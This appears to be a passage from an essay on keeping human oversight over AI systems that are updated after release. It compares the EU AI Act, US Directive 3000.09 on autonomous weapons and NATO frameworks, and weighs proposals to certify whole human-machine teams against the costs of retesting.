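The system must be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, disregard its output, and stop it. Organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

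A **substantial modification** is either a change to the system's intended purpose or a change that the provider did not plan in the initial assessment and that affects whether the system meets the requirements. It triggers a new assessment. A company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

**Continued learning** after release does not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined the changes in advance and documented them for the initial assessment, which is similar to the FDA's plans. Providers must also reduce the risk that a system learns from its own biased outputs.

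After a system is sold, the provider must collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime. Users must monitor it too, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk.

Amendments in 2026 postponed most of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act itself lists, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. In general, a system already on the market when the rules take effect must meet them only if its design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities have a separate, later deadline. This spares providers from reassessing every old product at once, but it also gives them a reason to avoid major improvements or to describe them as minor.

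The Act covers more of the human-machine team than the FDA's plans do, because it regulates the people who oversee a system as well as its design. But the provider assesses the system, the user trains the overseer, and nobody has to test the system and overseer together, before release or after an update. An overseer could therefore have a certificate, a stop button and formal authority, and still miss most of an updated system's errors.

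### Weapons

The AI Act does not apply to military systems. In the United States, Defense Department Directive 3000.09 covers autonomy in weapons. The version of 25 January 2023 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. A later version of such a weapon can need a new review if its algorithms, mission, targets or operating environment differ substantially.

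The directive also requires retesting when a system changes after passing its initial operational tests. Testers must check that the change has not damaged critical safety features. They do this with a *regression test*, which repeats earlier tests to see whether something that used to work has stopped working. They also look for new operating states and test those separately. These requirements cover changes that come from machine learning as well.

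In the initial operational tests, people use the weapon in realistic conditions, and the armed services must certify that operators have been trained. The directive therefore has the strictest requirements of the three for human operators before a weapon enters service. After a change, though, its explicit requirements mainly cover the software.

| Rule | Changes that can go ahead | Changes that need a new approval | Does it test the team? |
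|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plan | Planned changes that pass the agreed tests | Other changes with a significant effect on safety or effectiveness | Sometimes at first approval, not as a rule after each update |
| EU AI Act | Changes planned in the initial assessment, and minor ones | Unplanned changes that affect compliance, and new purposes | No, it regulates the system and its overseers separately |
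| Directive 3000.09 | Changes that pass retesting | Substantial changes to algorithms, missions, targets or environment | Yes before use, but retesting centres on the software |

The victim detector could pass a test of the machine alone under any of these rules, even though its team fell from 100 correct images to 90 when the detector improved from 80 to 90. A good regression test would reveal the detector's 10 new errors, but not that the operator no longer opens daytime images.

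No international equivalent exists yet. Article 36 of the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges its parties to review whether new weapons are lawful, and the International Committee of the Red Cross interprets this duty as covering significantly modified weapons too. By the end of 2026, more than a decade of UN talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons had produced no binding rules. The United States and Russia have resisted such rules.

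### Oversight over a system's whole life

Laws usually intervene at particular moments, such as approval or a major change, but Boardman and McNeish describe three frameworks that spread control over a system's whole life. One is the "sunrise" diagram submitted to the UN expert group on autonomous weapons. It divides a weapon's life into six stages and shows who can influence the weapon in each. The diagram helps identify the many people involved, but it does not specify how much control each person needs.

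A framework by Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum combines three layers of control with three periods. The table gives some of Boardman and McNeish's examples.

| Layer | Before deployment | During deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Law, standards, legal review | Rules of engagement, legal advice to commanders | Review of whether the policy worked |
| People and organisation | Training, division of tasks | Monitoring, a record of who is responsible | Incident analysis, review of training |
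| Technical | Testing, analysis of possible failures | Rapid retests after retraining, limits for each mission | Use of the collected data for the next version |

A team that follows these examples too literally may leave a gap. Testers recheck the machine during deployment, as soon as someone retrains it, but the review of the operators' training comes after the deployment ends. A search team could install a new detector on Monday, retest it on Tuesday, and work with unprepared operators until the end of the season.

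The system lifecycle from the NATO group HFM-330 partly closes this gap. It runs from law and policy through design, testing, training and use to a debrief, and returns to earlier stages when the system, the policy or the environment changes. Testers should formally assess human control as well as the machine's performance, and debriefs should examine how people use the system, especially after someone has retrained it. Staff also need a way to report a loss of control.

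The group drafted sample requirements for the six dimensions of control, with blanks for each project to fill in. One requires that a system provide "[sufficient time]" for a trained person to understand the situation, decide and act. For the search robot, this could become "at least 25 seconds between the alert and the first irreversible act". Filling in the blanks is most of the work. Unless a project replaces "sufficient" with a number, no test after an update can show that the system fails the requirement.

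Boardman and McNeish leave two problems open. One is how to reassess control quickly during an operation, when the surroundings, the chain of command or the machine has just changed. The other is that people can control each system separately and still lose control of the combination. Suppose one operator handles three robots, each robot sends 12 alerts an hour, and each alert takes two minutes to deal with. One robot would take up 24 minutes an hour, but all three would take 72. Each robot could pass its own test, but the operator would fall further behind every hour.

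### Certifying the team

HFM-322, a NATO workshop on meaningful human control, proposed certifying the whole human-machine team, not just the machine. For a search team, a certificate might cover specific operators using a specific version of the robot in a certain kind of building for 12 months. To get it, the team would have to catch enough planted errors, take over within the time allowed, and work safely without the robot. An update, a new operator or a different kind of building would each put part of the certificate in doubt.

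Aviation already has similar rules. Pilots of large aircraft need a qualification for each type, they repeat checks in a simulator, and regulators decide how much extra training a new variant requires. However, the authorities certify the aircraft and the pilot separately, so an error in the assumptions that connect them can affect both. The approval of the 737 MAX, for example, wrongly assumed that pilots would react to a failure within seconds.

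Testing every combination of operator and robot version would quickly become unmanageable, since ten operators and four versions already make 40 pairs. A practical scheme would certify operators for a family of versions and add a short test when a new version changes what operators have to notice or do. It would also need random checks, because a team can prepare for a scheduled test.

The evidence on updates supports certifying the team more than testing the machine, but nobody has shown that certified teams are safer. The main risk of certification is false reassurance, because a certificate records how a team performed on a few days, and an operator's habits can change within weeks.

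### The case against strict rules

Retesting takes time and money. Suppose a rescue service has 40 operators and a full test takes each of them four hours. One round takes 160 hours, so retesting after monthly updates would take 1,920 hours a year, more than one person's full-time job. The service could bundle ordinary updates into two releases a year, which would reduce testing to 320 hours. It could also test a sample of operators first and test the others only if the results get worse. Small organisations would still find this hard, and may keep an old version because they can't afford the testing needed to approve a better one.

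Delaying a change can also lead to deaths. Suppose the current detector misses 20 people in 1,000 and a fix would reduce this to 10. If teams search 200 occupied rooms while the fix awaits approval, they will miss two more people on average than with the fix. Security flaws can be just as urgent, and six months would be too long to wait for a repair.

This is a good reason to have a fast route, but not to skip the test. The team could install the urgent fix at once and narrow the robot's authority until the retest, for example by having the operator confirm every "no victim" report. Changes that only take authority away from a machine generally need less evidence, as long as people still have the skill and time to do the work. The FDA's plans offer another way to save time, because the manufacturer agrees on the tests before it needs the fix.

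The objection that rules produce paperwork is harder to answer. An organisation can meet a requirement for human oversight by naming an overseer, and a requirement for retesting by repeating a test it knows the system will pass. A threshold for major changes also gives a company a reason to split one large change into ten small ones. In each case the paperwork would be correct, but the person in charge would have only nominal control. Regulators can reduce the splitting of changes by comparing each version with the one they approved. To address token oversight and testing, they would have to observe operators at work, which costs more than reading documents.

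One sign that a rule is enforced is that it sometimes holds a system back. After five months, Doctronic's AI was still in its first phase, with physicians approving every prescription renewal. The stages may have been working as intended, or it may just take a long time to collect 250 renewals in each class of drug.
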